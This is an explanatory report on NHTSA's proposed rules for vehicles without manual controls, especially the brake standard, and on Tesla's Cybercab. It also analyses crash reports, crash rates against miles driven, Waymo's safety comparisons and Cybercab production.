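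Because there is no pedal to press, the tester in the proposed procedure sends an electronic braking command at the strength the maker has specified. The stopping distance is measured from the moment the command is sent. If the brakes again take 0.3 seconds to respond, the result is again 63.4 meters. If the car's network delays the command by an extra 0.1 seconds, the distance grows by 2.8 meters and the car still passes. Crowell & Moring reported that NHTSA regards the two starting points as functionally equivalent.

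An electronic command can test the brakes fairly, but choosing that command is harder than pressing a pedal. Ganesh Shete, a vehicle compliance specialist, pointed out in Automotive Testing Technology International that the industry has not agreed on which electronic signal is equivalent to a panic stop. One car's signal may specify a rate of slowing, while another's specifies a force or how far an actuator should move. NHTSA would rely on each maker's specification, and an outside laboratory would need the maker's confidential list of signals to run the test.

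In 2019 the agency listed other possible test methods: letting the ADS drive normally, running a programmed test mode, controlling the car from outside, and using simulation. A later volume of research for the agency, *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, studied how to test brakes and stability control in cars without manual controls. Each method has drawbacks. A programmed mode, for example, is easy to repeat, but the tester has to trust that the car brakes the same way on the road.

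Shete found another gap in the test with hot brakes. After repeated braking has heated them, the car gets two stops from 100 km/h and must make at least one within 89 meters. Heat makes brake pads grip less. If they lose a fifth of their grip and press as hard as before, the car from the example slows at 5.6 m/s² and needs about 77 meters. But a computer programmed to slow the car at 7 m/s² will press the pads harder to compensate, keeping the distance at 63 meters. The proposal leaves open whether testers should switch off this correction to measure the brakes themselves. Leaving it on shows how the car would actually stop, but could hide how little braking force the hardware has in reserve.

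Several other limits would stay the same. No wheel may lock for more than a tenth of a second above 15 km/h, and the car may not have a switch that turns off its anti-lock brakes.

### Parking brakes, warnings and a passenger's request to stop

A parking brake must hold the car still for five minutes on a 20 percent slope, facing uphill and downhill. On a fully loaded Cybercab, the brake must resist a pull of about 730 pounds. The proposal keeps this test but would drop the requirement that the brake work by friction, so a manufacturer could use a mechanical lock in the drivetrain. The friction requirement comes from an older standard, from a time when a parking brake might also have to serve as the emergency brake. The brake would still have to stay engaged mechanically, because a brake held on by electricity alone could release if the power failed.

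The brake warning light must currently be in the driver's view. In a car without manual controls, it would have to be visible from every seat, because NHTSA tentatively concluded that passengers need the information to decide whether to use the car. The Cybercab's wide touchscreen faces both seats, so Tesla should easily meet this requirement. The light would not have to come on when the parking brake is applied, since the ADS monitors that brake. NHTSA also asked whether a phone notification or another alert in the car might work better than a light. A spoken alert would reach blind passengers.

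The proposal sets no rules for how a passenger can stop the car. NHTSA wrote that it was "taking no position at this time" on how passengers should be able to request a stop or how the ADS should respond. Tesla would therefore still decide how the Cybercab's Pull Over and Stop buttons work, and NHTSA would step in only if it considered them defective. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* objected that passengers may have no way to intervene if the software fails. A brake pedal would give them some protection, though NHTSA is right that they could also press it by mistake in moving traffic.

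### The other standards

In July 2026 the Department of Transportation published an agenda with eight planned or pending rules to adapt ten standards (Sidley, *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). Five of the rules had reached the proposal stage by the end of October.

| Standard | Change for vehicles without manual controls | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 102, gear display | No gear display | Proposed in March 2026 |
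| 103 and 104, windshield | No required defrosting, wiping or washing | Proposed in March 2026 |
| 110, tire placard | More flexible placard rules | Proposed on April 1, 2026 |
| 135, brakes | No foot brake or manual parking brake control | Proposed on June 26, 2026 |
| 108, lighting | No unneeded manual controls | Proposed in October 2026 |
| 111, mirrors and rear view | Sensors must detect test objects | On the July agenda |
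| 126, stability control | A rule that doesn't assume a steering wheel | On the July agenda |
| 201 and 208, crash protection | Changes to the sun visor requirement | On the July agenda |

The March and April proposals are minor compared with the one on brakes. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 to Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) drew only 11 comments. On windshields, NHTSA reasoned that wipers and defrosters don't meet the same safety need when nobody inside has to see the road, though makers could still install them. The tire placard, which lists recommended tire pressures, normally goes on the pillar beside the driver's door, a location that means little in a car without a driver. Comments on that change were due May 1, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA’s Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026).

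NHTSA announced the lighting proposal on October 23. One of its two parts would remove manual light controls that a driverless car doesn't need (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*). This could settle how the Cybercab can comply without a driver to cancel a turn signal or switch off the high beams.

The other part would allow steady blue-green lamps that show other road users when an ADS is driving. They could come on only when nobody in the vehicle is expected to watch the road, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. The lamps would be optional, so a police officer could not assume that a car without them had a human driver. Mercedes-Benz and China had already adopted the color, according to Dow's *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for robotaxis, following Mercedes/China* (2026).

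Carter (2026) argued in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* that the proposal was tailored to Tesla because no other company has a car without a steering wheel. But Zoox also has one, and its exemption covers lighting too. Tesla would still benefit more, because it plans to build far more cars than an exemption allows.

Mirrors matter more to the Cybercab than anything else on the list except brakes. The current rear-view test checks whether the camera image would let a driver see cylinders placed behind the car. In July, NHTSA was still only planning to replace this with requirements for detecting the cylinders, which would suit a car that relies on software to detect what is behind it.

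Even if NHTSA finishes all eight rules, some requirements written for drivers will remain. The agenda does not include FMVSS 101, on controls and displays, which Sidley considers a candidate for a later update, or FMVSS 205, on window glass, from which Zoox also needed an exemption. Some designs will therefore probably still need individual exemptions, although NHTSA has said these "may no longer be necessary."

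### Objections to the brake proposal

AAMVA (2026), the association of U.S. state and Canadian motor vehicle administrators, asked NHTSA to keep manual brakes for passengers and emergency crews. It wrote that police and fire crews have long relied on manual controls to handle vehicles in emergencies. It also asked NHTSA to delay the change until the agency has decided how a passenger's stop control should work alongside the ADS.

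The Cybercab shows why the states are worried. If one loses power, an officer can't use its computer to brake, and nobody inside can slow it with a pedal while crews push it. NHTSA's main objection to a pedal is that a passenger might interfere with the ADS. A manual brake that worked only when the ADS was off would address both concerns, but neither the agency nor AAMVA suggested one.

AAMVA agreed with NHTSA that commands from outside the car should not be the only way to brake. It added that anyone who drives a car remotely must hold a suitable license, wherever they are. The brake proposal would not settle the licensing question, because the states license drivers.

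The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026) asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal. The federation argued that the agency should first set standards for automated driving and make companies meet them before putting vehicles on the road. It cited a July 8 letter to developers in which NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. The vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares and traffic cones.

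The unions are right that better brake rules would not prevent such incidents, but neither would a foot pedal in an empty taxi. NHTSA could reply that it can remove a useless requirement while it works on a new one. The unions' argument is stronger when it concerns the order of the changes, because removing the old rules first would let companies put large numbers of cars on the road while there is still no federal driving test for them to pass.

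In *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026), posted before NHTSA published the proposal, the industrial security blogger at Chemical Facility Security News wanted the new standard to include protection against hacking, because electronic controls matter more in a car that drives itself. The proposed test makes this protection more relevant, since a laboratory would need a way to send braking commands into the car, and the maker would have to keep everyone else from using it.

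NHTSA has to respond to significant comments when it issues a final rule, so it may not answer AAMVA and the unions until then.

### The missing standard for driving

The federal brake standard, FMVSS 135, tests whether a car can stop on command, but no federal standard yet tests whether an ADS gives that command at the right time. Two driverless cars with identical brakes could both pass FMVSS 135 even if only one of them would brake early enough to avoid a stopped truck. At 45 mph, each car needs about 29 meters to stop once the brakes act, so a car that detects the truck at 60 meters stops in time, while one that detects it at 25 meters hits it. According to Sidley, NHTSA acknowledged that its proposal doesn't cover whether a car brakes when traffic requires it.

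In December 2020, NHTSA asked for comments on a possible driving standard in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), which divided the driving task into sensing, perception, planning and control. In July 2026, the Department of Transportation still classed the work as pre-rule, and there was no draft standard. NHTSA plans to ask the public how to measure an ADS's performance, then identify skills that the agency can test. Sidley doubted that NHTSA would finish the standards under the current administration.

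One reason for the delay is that the Safety Act requires standards to be objective, so that a carmaker can tell in advance whether its vehicle will pass. This is simple for a stopping distance but harder for driving behavior. NHTSA might, for example, design a test in which a dummy child steps out from behind a parked van. If it published the exact position and timing, a company could tune its software to that case and still do badly when the child came from the other side. If it varied the details without warning, two tests of the same car might give different results. A large set of scenarios with published ranges would help, but it would cost more to run and still cover only a small part of what happens on a street.

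Countries working through the United Nations have drafted a regulation that relies heavily on a "safety case", the maker's documented argument that its system is safe. NHTSA took comments on the draft until March 10, 2026, according to APTA (2026), the American public transit association. A safety case can cover situations that a track test can't, but someone has to judge the argument. That is hard to fit into a system where makers certify their own cars.

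NHTSA also withdrew a voluntary program called AV STEP on June 26, 2026, the same day it published the brake proposal. Under the program, which the agency had proposed in January 2025, companies would have reported to the agency on their driverless fleets and had an independent assessor review their safety work, in exchange for possible exemptions. Crowell & Moring quoted the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, as warning that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits for most companies. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, wanted the program to be mandatory. NHTSA concluded that few companies would join. That was a good reason to drop a voluntary program, but it also supports the council's view that companies won't accept much scrutiny unless they have to.

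For now, NHTSA relies on its power to order recalls for safety defects, which it can use even when no standard covers the defect. This power extends to dangerous software, but NHTSA usually needs evidence from the road first, and gathering it takes time. Its investigation of how Tesla's software performs in poor visibility, for example, has lasted more than two years without an announced outcome.

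### Whether a final rule would help cars already built

Existing Cybercabs must meet the standards in force when Tesla built them, so a later rule probably wouldn't make them compliant. NHTSA's windshield proposal, for example, would apply to vehicles manufactured at least 180 days after the agency publishes the final rule. If NHTSA gave the brake rule the same delay and published it on March 1, 2027, cars built before August 28 would still need a foot brake.

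NHTSA could shorten the wait. The Safety Act normally requires at least 180 days before a new standard takes effect, but the agency can set an earlier date for good cause. It could also let automakers follow the new rule early. Neither step would normally apply retroactively to the Cybercabs that have carried passengers since September 2026.

The brake rule would not be enough for newer cars either, unless Tesla's argument about mirrors succeeds. A Cybercab built after the brake rule took effect could lawfully have no brake pedal, but its lack of mirrors would still violate FMVSS 111. Tesla would also have to wait for a rule changing that standard, which NHTSA had not yet proposed when it published its July agenda.

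For cars already on the road, an exemption is more promising than a new standard, because NHTSA can now exempt vehicles built before its decision. The exemption would allow the cars to lack the required equipment from then on, but it probably wouldn't excuse Tesla for certifying them earlier if they didn't comply with the standards. NHTSA is examining that certification in the audit it opened in September.

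## What the crash and mileage records show

Tesla's Robotaxi service had 43 reported crashes between July 2025 and September 2026, 24 of them with no safety monitor in the car, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. Four of the 24 appear to have involved driverless Cybercabs, all at about 5 mph or less. Tesla's driverless taxis had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, which is enough to estimate roughly how often they have minor collisions, but far too little to show how often they would kill or seriously injure someone.

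### Where the crash reports come from

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that make or run automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers any crash on a public road in which the ADS was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must still report a crash if its software handed over control at the last moment. The order also covers crashes that a car helps cause without touching anything, for example by braking so suddenly that two cars behind it collide.

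A company has five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to a hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit. For an ADS, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed. Reports of less serious ADS crashes are due by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company has to report a crash only if its car hit something or was the sole vehicle involved. Tesla would therefore have to report $500 of damage if a Robotaxi backed into another car, but not if another driver backed into a stationary Robotaxi.

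The reporting rules are looser for Level 2 systems, such as the one in customers' Teslas. Companies don't have to report a crash just because it damaged property or a vehicle was towed, so most minor collisions never appear in the data.

NHTSA doesn't collect the mileage needed to turn these counts into rates. Its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. It also says companies must report crashes before verifying what happened, so early reports can be wrong or incomplete. In February 2026, Electrek found that Tesla had changed an earlier Robotaxi report to add an injury that needed hospital treatment.

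Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the written account of the crash confidential. Tesla at first withheld the written account of every Robotaxi crash, but in 2026 it filed new versions of the reports that made many of the accounts public. One of the new versions, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13648*, shows that a Model Y was stopped at a red light when it and a city bus made contact. The earlier public version would have given the speed and the damage, but not the sequence of events.

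Tesla again withheld the accounts of four crashes, these involving Cybercab test cars, according to AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese report. NHTSA can read the full versions. According to a presentation by NHTSA (2026), its analysts used such accounts to sort 1,493 automated-vehicle crashes by type, and also examined which vehicle had the right of way. Outsiders can't do that when a crash's description is blacked out.

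### Robotaxi crashes with and without a monitor

Tesla reported 14 crashes in the service's first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Motorhead later put the total at 19 crashes with a monitor on board. Two of those crashes injured someone, and one injury led to hospital treatment.

Tesla began removing safety monitors in January 2026, but the first crashes without a monitor were in May. There were three a month from May through July, nine in August and six in September. These 24 crashes probably include the four involving driverless Cybercabs, in which case the other 20 involved Model Ys.

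One of the 24 caused an injury reported as needing hospital treatment. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* probably describes this case. In September a Model Y with two riders drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, and one rider later "alleged they sought medical care". Tesla had to report the claim whether or not it agreed.

In five of the 43 crashes, a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. In four of those, the car had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* describes one from January 2026. The monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator took over the stationary car, drove on and crashed at 9 mph. Motorhead considered Tesla at fault in all five and objected that the company had reported its system as "verified engaged" each time. That entry may be correct,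 because NHTSA counts a system as engaged if it was driving at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. But it means some crashes in the ADS data were caused by human drivers.

Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, noted that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision. Companies report only crashes, so the reports would leave out any takeover that ended without one. Without knowing how many of those there were, nobody outside Tesla can tell how risky remote driving is.

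### How far the cars have driven

All the mileage figures come from Tesla or from estimates based on its statements. The company's figures imply about 700,000 paid miles by November 2025, nearly all with a monitor in the car. For cars without a monitor, reports gave more than 380,000 miles by July 2026, and Tesla claimed one million in early September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Motorhead reported nearly 2 million by the end of September.

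Taken at face value, these figures mean that Tesla's driverless cars covered almost as many miles in September as in all the months before it. They had 18 crashes in the first million miles and six in the second, which would make the September crash rate about a third of the earlier one, although Motorhead wrote that crashes "surged" in August and September and had grown faster than mileage. The drop may not be real, because Tesla could have passed one million miles some weeks before it announced the figure, and late reports may still add to September's count.

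Paid miles are also an incomplete measure, because a taxi can crash while driving empty to its next rider. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15809*, from June, an SUV changed lanes, hit another car and then struck a Robotaxi that was waiting at a red arrow with no passengers. A rate that counts such crashes but leaves out the empty miles is too high.

### The eight reported Cybercab collisions

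The data NHTSA released on November 16, 2026, include eight Cybercab crashes. Four involved driverless cars, and four involved test cars with a steering wheel, pedals and a person supervising. Loynds gives most of the circumstances.

| Place | Car | What happened | Who was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Driverless | Hit a pothole at 5 mph | No other driver involved |
| Austin | Driverless | Another car hit it in a parking lot | Probably the other driver |
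| Austin | Driverless | Another vehicle hit it from behind in traffic | Probably the other driver |
| Austin | Driverless | Crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the curb at 3 mph | The Cybercab or a remote driver |
| Austin | Test car | Crashed at 5 mph, with a minor injury treated in a hospital | Unknown |
| Lehi, Utah | Test car | Collided with an SUV at 11 mph | Unknown |
| Philadelphia | Test car | Collided with a passenger car at 53 mph, injuries unknown | Unknown |
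| Tampa, Florida | Test car | Property damage | Unknown |

Two details in the table are uncertain. AutoPro puts the 53 mph crash on a highway in Philadelphia, but Loynds's wording could also mean it happened in Florida. Loynds also doesn't make clear whether the person hurt in Austin was in a test car. They probably were, because AutoPro reports no injuries in the driverless crashes, and Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* states that both crashes with reported injuries involved cars with a test driver.

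The sidewalk crash may be the most worrying of the driverless ones, although it was one of the slowest, at 3 mph. It did little harm, but either the car's software or the person steering it got the position of the road wrong, and someone could have been walking on the sidewalk. The two crashes in which another vehicle hit the Cybercab are weaker evidence of how it drives, though it might have been partly at fault in those too, for instance if it had stopped where nobody would expect it to.

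The test-car crashes may have been more serious than they sound. Tesla treats these cars as Level 2, so it had to report a crash only if someone died or went to a hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The crash in Tampa, listed as property damage, presumably involved an airbag, unless Tesla reported more than it had to. Minor collisions of test Cybercabs would not appear in the records.

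That classification is debatable. NHTSA's order counts a prototype ADS as an ADS, even with a safety driver on board. If the test Cybercabs run an early version of the taxi software, Tesla arguably should report their minor crashes too.

The 53 mph crash is too little evidence for AutoPro's conclusion that high speeds remain the biggest technical barrier for Tesla's program, because it is a single crash with an unknown cause. The low speeds of the driverless crashes don't show that Cybercabs are safe at higher speeds either, since at least one Cybercab trip in the early weeks had to avoid highways.

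A ninth crash happened in October, too late to be included in the November data. *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes photographs of a Cybercab on South Broad Street without the outer panel of its left door. Nobody has established who was at fault or whether software was driving. Tesla had no permit to run automated vehicles in Pennsylvania, so this was probably a supervised test car. The Cybercab's plastic panels are held on by fasteners, and even a light collision can knock them off. The window was intact and the structure underneath did not look bent.

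### A crash rate and its uncertainty

Dividing 24 crashes by 2 million miles gives 12 per million miles, or about one every 83,000 miles. The count is small enough for chance to matter, and the same cars driving the same distance again might have 18 crashes or 30. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which shows how far a count is likely to stray from the average. For a count of 24, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average is 15.4 to 35.7 crashes.

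| Group | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on board, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | about 800,000 | 17.5 | 9.6 to 29.4 |
| No monitor, to September 2026 | 24 | about 2 million | 12 | 7.7 to 17.9 |
| Driverless Cybercabs | 4 | not published | unknown | unknown |

The ranges for cars with and without a monitor overlap, so these figures don't show whether removing the monitors made crashes more or less frequent. The software, the cities and the streets also changed between the two periods. The ranges account only for chance, not for errors in the mileage.

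Even exact mileage would not yet give a precise crash rate for the Cybercab alone. The 95 percent range for a count of four runs from 1.1 to 10.2, so the highest plausible rate would be more than nine times the lowest.

### What no serious crashes can prove

A fleet with no serious crashes may simply not have driven far enough to have one. The rule of three is a quick way to calculate how much such a record can prove. If serious crashes happen at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is

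P(0) = e^(−rn)

At 95 percent confidence, the highest rate compatible with a clean record is about 3/*n*. At that rate, a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3.

One million miles without a serious crash is compatible with a rate as high as three serious crashes per million miles. Tesla's driverless taxis had covered 2 million miles by the end of September, apparently without a serious injury, which is compatible with a rate as high as 1.5 per million. Human drivers have roughly 0.2 crashes with a serious injury per million miles in the cities where Waymo operates, according to figures Waymo has published. Tesla's record so far is compatible with a system much safer than human drivers and also with one seven times as dangerous.

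Deaths are much rarer. NHTSA's early estimates put the US rate at about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024 and about 1.1 in 2025. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was below the 2025 national rate, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000011, or about 270 million, miles without a death, and more if any occurred.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.1 per 100 million |
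|---|---|
| 0 | 270 million |
| 1 | 430 million |
| 2 | 570 million |

At 50,000 miles a year each, the 1,107 Cybercabs on Tesla's Texas list in late November would take about five years to drive a combined 270 million miles. By then Tesla would have replaced the software many times, and an old version's record is only partial evidence about a new one. Researchers therefore look at more frequent events, such as injuries and airbag deployments, but a system could be good at avoiding minor injuries and still make a rare, fatal mistake.

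### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

When Tesla announced one million unsupervised miles, Waymo had driven about 200 million. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about two deaths over 200 million miles, so even Waymo has driven too little to prove much about fatal crashes, though it has driven enough to measure injuries.

In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a Waymo team led by Kristofer Kusano compared the crash rates of the company's driverless cars with those of human drivers. The paper covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. The team took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA's order requires. For the human rate, it used police records and traffic estimates from the same areas, limited to similar vehicles and types of road. It compared how often vehicles were in crashes that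 injured someone, opened an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury, regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo's rate was lower on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists were also much rarer. Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types the team compared. Waymo later extended the comparison on its website to 127 million miles, through September 2025, and reported about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

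Waymo's own staff did the analysis and Waymo supplied the mileage, which are fair grounds for objection. The crash reports are public, so outsiders can check the crash counts but not the mileage. Inflated mileage could account for all of a 90 percent reduction only if Waymo had overstated it tenfold, which is hard to believe of a company whose cars are so visible.

The human figures need adjusting too, because police never hear about many minor crashes. Waymo's team raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for this, and a smaller adjustment would shrink Waymo's advantage. Serious injuries are less affected because they are usually reported.

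Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars without automatic braking. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer insurance claims for injuries than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Neither study compared Waymo with a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

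The results also apply only to the conditions Waymo drove in. The 2025 study left out freeways, where crashes are less frequent per mile but more violent. The results do not apply to Tesla, which uses different software and has no lidar. They do show that a driverless taxi can be safer than human drivers in several American cities. For a similar study, Tesla would have to publish data that includes its driverless mileage by city and type of road.

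### Why the raw counts mislead

In spring 2026, Audacy reported that Waymo had had 60 incidents in Austin since the previous June. Tesla had 17 over roughly the same period. These counts don't show which company's taxis were safer, because Waymo had far more cars in Texas and Audacy gave no mileage for either company.

Crash reports per mile are an unreliable measure of safety. Motorhead counted more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. Divided by Waymo's 200 million driverless miles, that is about 13 per million, close to Tesla's 12. The comparison is very rough, because the reports include Zoox's crashes and tests with safety drivers, and many date from before NHTSA raised its damage threshold in 2025. But Waymo also has strong evidence that it injures fewer people than human drivers do, which its rate of reports doesn't reflect.

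Many reports describe collisions that the automated car could hardly have avoided. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports* lists 33 Waymo crashes on one page of entries from August and September 2025, and in 18 of them the Waymo was standing still. A serious injury also doesn't show that the automated car drove badly. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a speeding SUV hitting a Waymo that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, seriously injuring the SUV's driver.

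Judging fault case by case would remove such crashes, but it would also introduce bias, because the company usually writes the only public account. Waymo's study avoided this by counting every crash for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

Tesla has to report minor collisions that human drivers don't, such as touching a pole in a parking lot, so its count includes crashes that are missing from most figures for people. National averages also include long freeway trips, on which cars cover many miles with few crashes, while a taxi spends most of its time among parked cars and junctions. Both differences make Tesla's record look worse by comparison, but having a safety monitor makes it look better by preventing some crashes.

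### Tesla's reading and its critics'

Tesla's supporters stress that the crashes have been minor. EVWire (2026) collected the written accounts of all 17 Austin crashes up to March and calculated an average speed of 5.9 mph. It found no major injuries, and in several cases a bus, a scooter or another car hit a stationary Tesla. This is good evidence that the early service didn't cause serious harm. But all or nearly all of those cars had a monitor on board, and the fleet was too small for serious crashes to be likely even if its software was worse than a human driver.

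Tesla relies more on data from its customers' cars. According to Motorhead, the company claims that drivers using Full Self-Driving have one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. But each of those cars has a driver who can correct the software. Motorhead also said Tesla's methods understate crashes. He counted 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which an airbag opened in a car using Tesla's driver assistance, well over twice as many as a year earlier. Use of the system has also grown, and more of it is now on city streets, so the increase alone doesn't show that the software has got worse.

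Critics of the taxis prefer to compare them with the average driver, who has a minor collision every 229,000 miles according to Tesla's safety reports. In February, Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles, so the taxis appeared to crash four times as often. The driverless cars, with one crash every 83,000 miles, appeared to crash a little under three times as often as the average driver.

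The critics' ratio is reliable only to the extent that both rates count the same kinds of crash. If only eight of the 24 driverless crashes were serious enough to count as minor collisions in Tesla's figure for human drivers, the taxis' rate would be one every 250,000 miles, slightly better than the human figure. The 95 percent range would run from one every 127,000 miles to one every 580,000. If all 24 count, the taxis are clearly worse. Nobody outside Tesla can tell which rate is right without knowing exactly what Tesla counts as a minor collision.

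The critics have a stronger argument when they say Tesla hasn't shown that its taxis are safer than human drivers. Tesla has the mileage, speeds and video needed for a comparison like Waymo's, but it hasn't published one for its Robotaxi service.

Crash reports also miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition about alleged speeding by Tesla's Model Y taxis and Cybercabs in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the agency's summary, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA is still deciding whether to open an investigation. An investigation would examine how the Cybercab drives, which the audit of Tesla's certification does not cover.

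## Production, cost, paid rides and private sale

By early December 2026, Tesla had more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas and was preparing to sell the first few to private buyers. It was building them at a rate far below the factory's stated capacity. At $29,990 the Cybercab is cheap for a new car, but the cost of a taxi ride depends less on that price than on how many miles the car drives with a paying passenger.

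### How Tesla builds the car

In an ordinary car factory, robots weld metal panels into a complete body shell, which goes through the paint shop. Workers then fit the seats, wiring and dashboard through the door openings, where only a few people can reach in at once.

Tesla planned to build the Cybercab by a different method, which it calls "Unboxed". The factory builds the front, rear, sides and floor as separate, nearly finished sections and joins them at the end. More people and robots can work on a section at once because they can reach it from every side. The main risk is that the sections may not line up, and the factory would discover this only when the car was almost complete.

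When Tesla presented the method to investors in March 2023, it predicted that production costs would fall by as much as half. It has not published figures showing whether the Cybercab line achieves this. In mid-2025 Tesla still planned to use the method, according to Teslarati, but it didn't name the method in its April and July 2026 shareholder letters, so it is unclear how much of the original plan the Texas line follows.

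### Targets and cars built

| Date | Tesla's target or stated capacity | Cybercabs built or listed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | At least 2 million a year | Prototypes only |
| April 2026 | Volume production starting in 2026 | About 50 at the factory |
| July 2026 | Capacity above 125,000 a year | Not published |
| September 2026 | No new target | About 1,000, by NHTSA's estimate |
| Late November and early December 2026 | One every 10 seconds, in the long run | 1,107 on Tesla's Texas list |

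In April, Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) described the Cybercab as "on schedule for volume production starting in 2026", although the line was then in pilot production. In July, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reported that production had begun, but Tesla did not claim to be producing in volume. The update no longer listed the Cybercab among the products due to enter production in 2026, probably because the first cars had already been built.

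The capacity figure is the number of cars the installed equipment could make in a year, and Tesla warned that it does not equal the current production rate. The same figure appeared in the October letter, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent. IndustryWeek's *Musk Says Tesla Ready to Ramp Output* had reported a year earlier that Tesla could already build about 125,000 Cybercabs in Texas. The article may have confused the Cybercab with the Cybertruck, because in April 2026 Tesla still gave that capacity only for the pickup.

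Tesla doesn't publish Cybercab production separately. Tesla (2026) reported building 7,004 "Other Models" in the third quarter, a group that includes the Cybertruck. Even if all of them were Cybercabs, that would be only 22 percent of the line's stated capacity for the quarter. Actual Cybercab production was probably much lower. Tesla's Texas list grew by about 90 Cybercabs a week in the fall, a rate of fewer than 5,000 a year.

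At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk set a long-term aim of one Cybercab every 10 seconds and suggested that Tesla might eventually reach one every five, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. He gave no date for either rate. A line running nonstop at the 10-second rate would build about 3.2 million cars a year. Tesla's factories together averaged one car every 17 seconds in the third quarter.

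### What limits output

Tesla said battery packs were the main near-term limit on how fast it could increase vehicle production. A pack is the finished battery, with its cells, wiring, cooling and case. Tesla was also making more of its 4680 cells, which are 46 mm wide and 80 mm long, for the Cybercab, the Semi truck and the Model Y.

Turning cells into packs is more likely to limit Cybercab production than the supply of cells. Tesla's Texas plant has the installed capacity to make more than 40 gigawatt-hours of 4680 cells a year. At about 48 kWh per car, 125,000 Cybercabs would need about 6 gigawatt-hours, or about 15 percent of that capacity.

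A shortage of packs would also force Tesla to choose which cars to build. In October its backlog of car orders was the largest in four years, according to 苏. Tesla has a financial reason to put Model Ys first where the two models compete for parts or workers, because a Model Y brings in its full price when a customer collects it, while a Cybercab in Tesla's own fleet earns money one ride at a time.

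Musk told investors in April that the Cybercab also had a completely new supply chain, according to a transcript from Equibles. One late part can hold up a whole car, so output of a new model usually starts slowly. Tesla certified the Cybercab without a federal exemption, so the limit of 2,500 cars a year that comes with an exemption does not apply.

Factory output may not be limiting the taxi service. Riders had seen fewer than half of the 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas list in late November. Musk said in July that Tesla was expanding the service cautiously for safety, according to Axios' *Tesla's push into AI and robotics is proving costly* (2026). If hundreds of finished cars were waiting to enter service, building more wouldn't have sped up the expansion.

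### Paid rides in Austin and other cities

In July 2026, Tesla began offering its employees Cybercab rides around the grounds of its Texas factory. Paid rides in Austin followed on September 3.

San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) reported that Musk sent out dozens of the cars that day, which is consistent with the 45 on Tesla's Texas list at the time. No monitor rode in them. The launch coverage did not describe the service area or fares, and the flat $4.20 that Tesla charged for the first Model Y rides is a poor guide to Cybercab fares.

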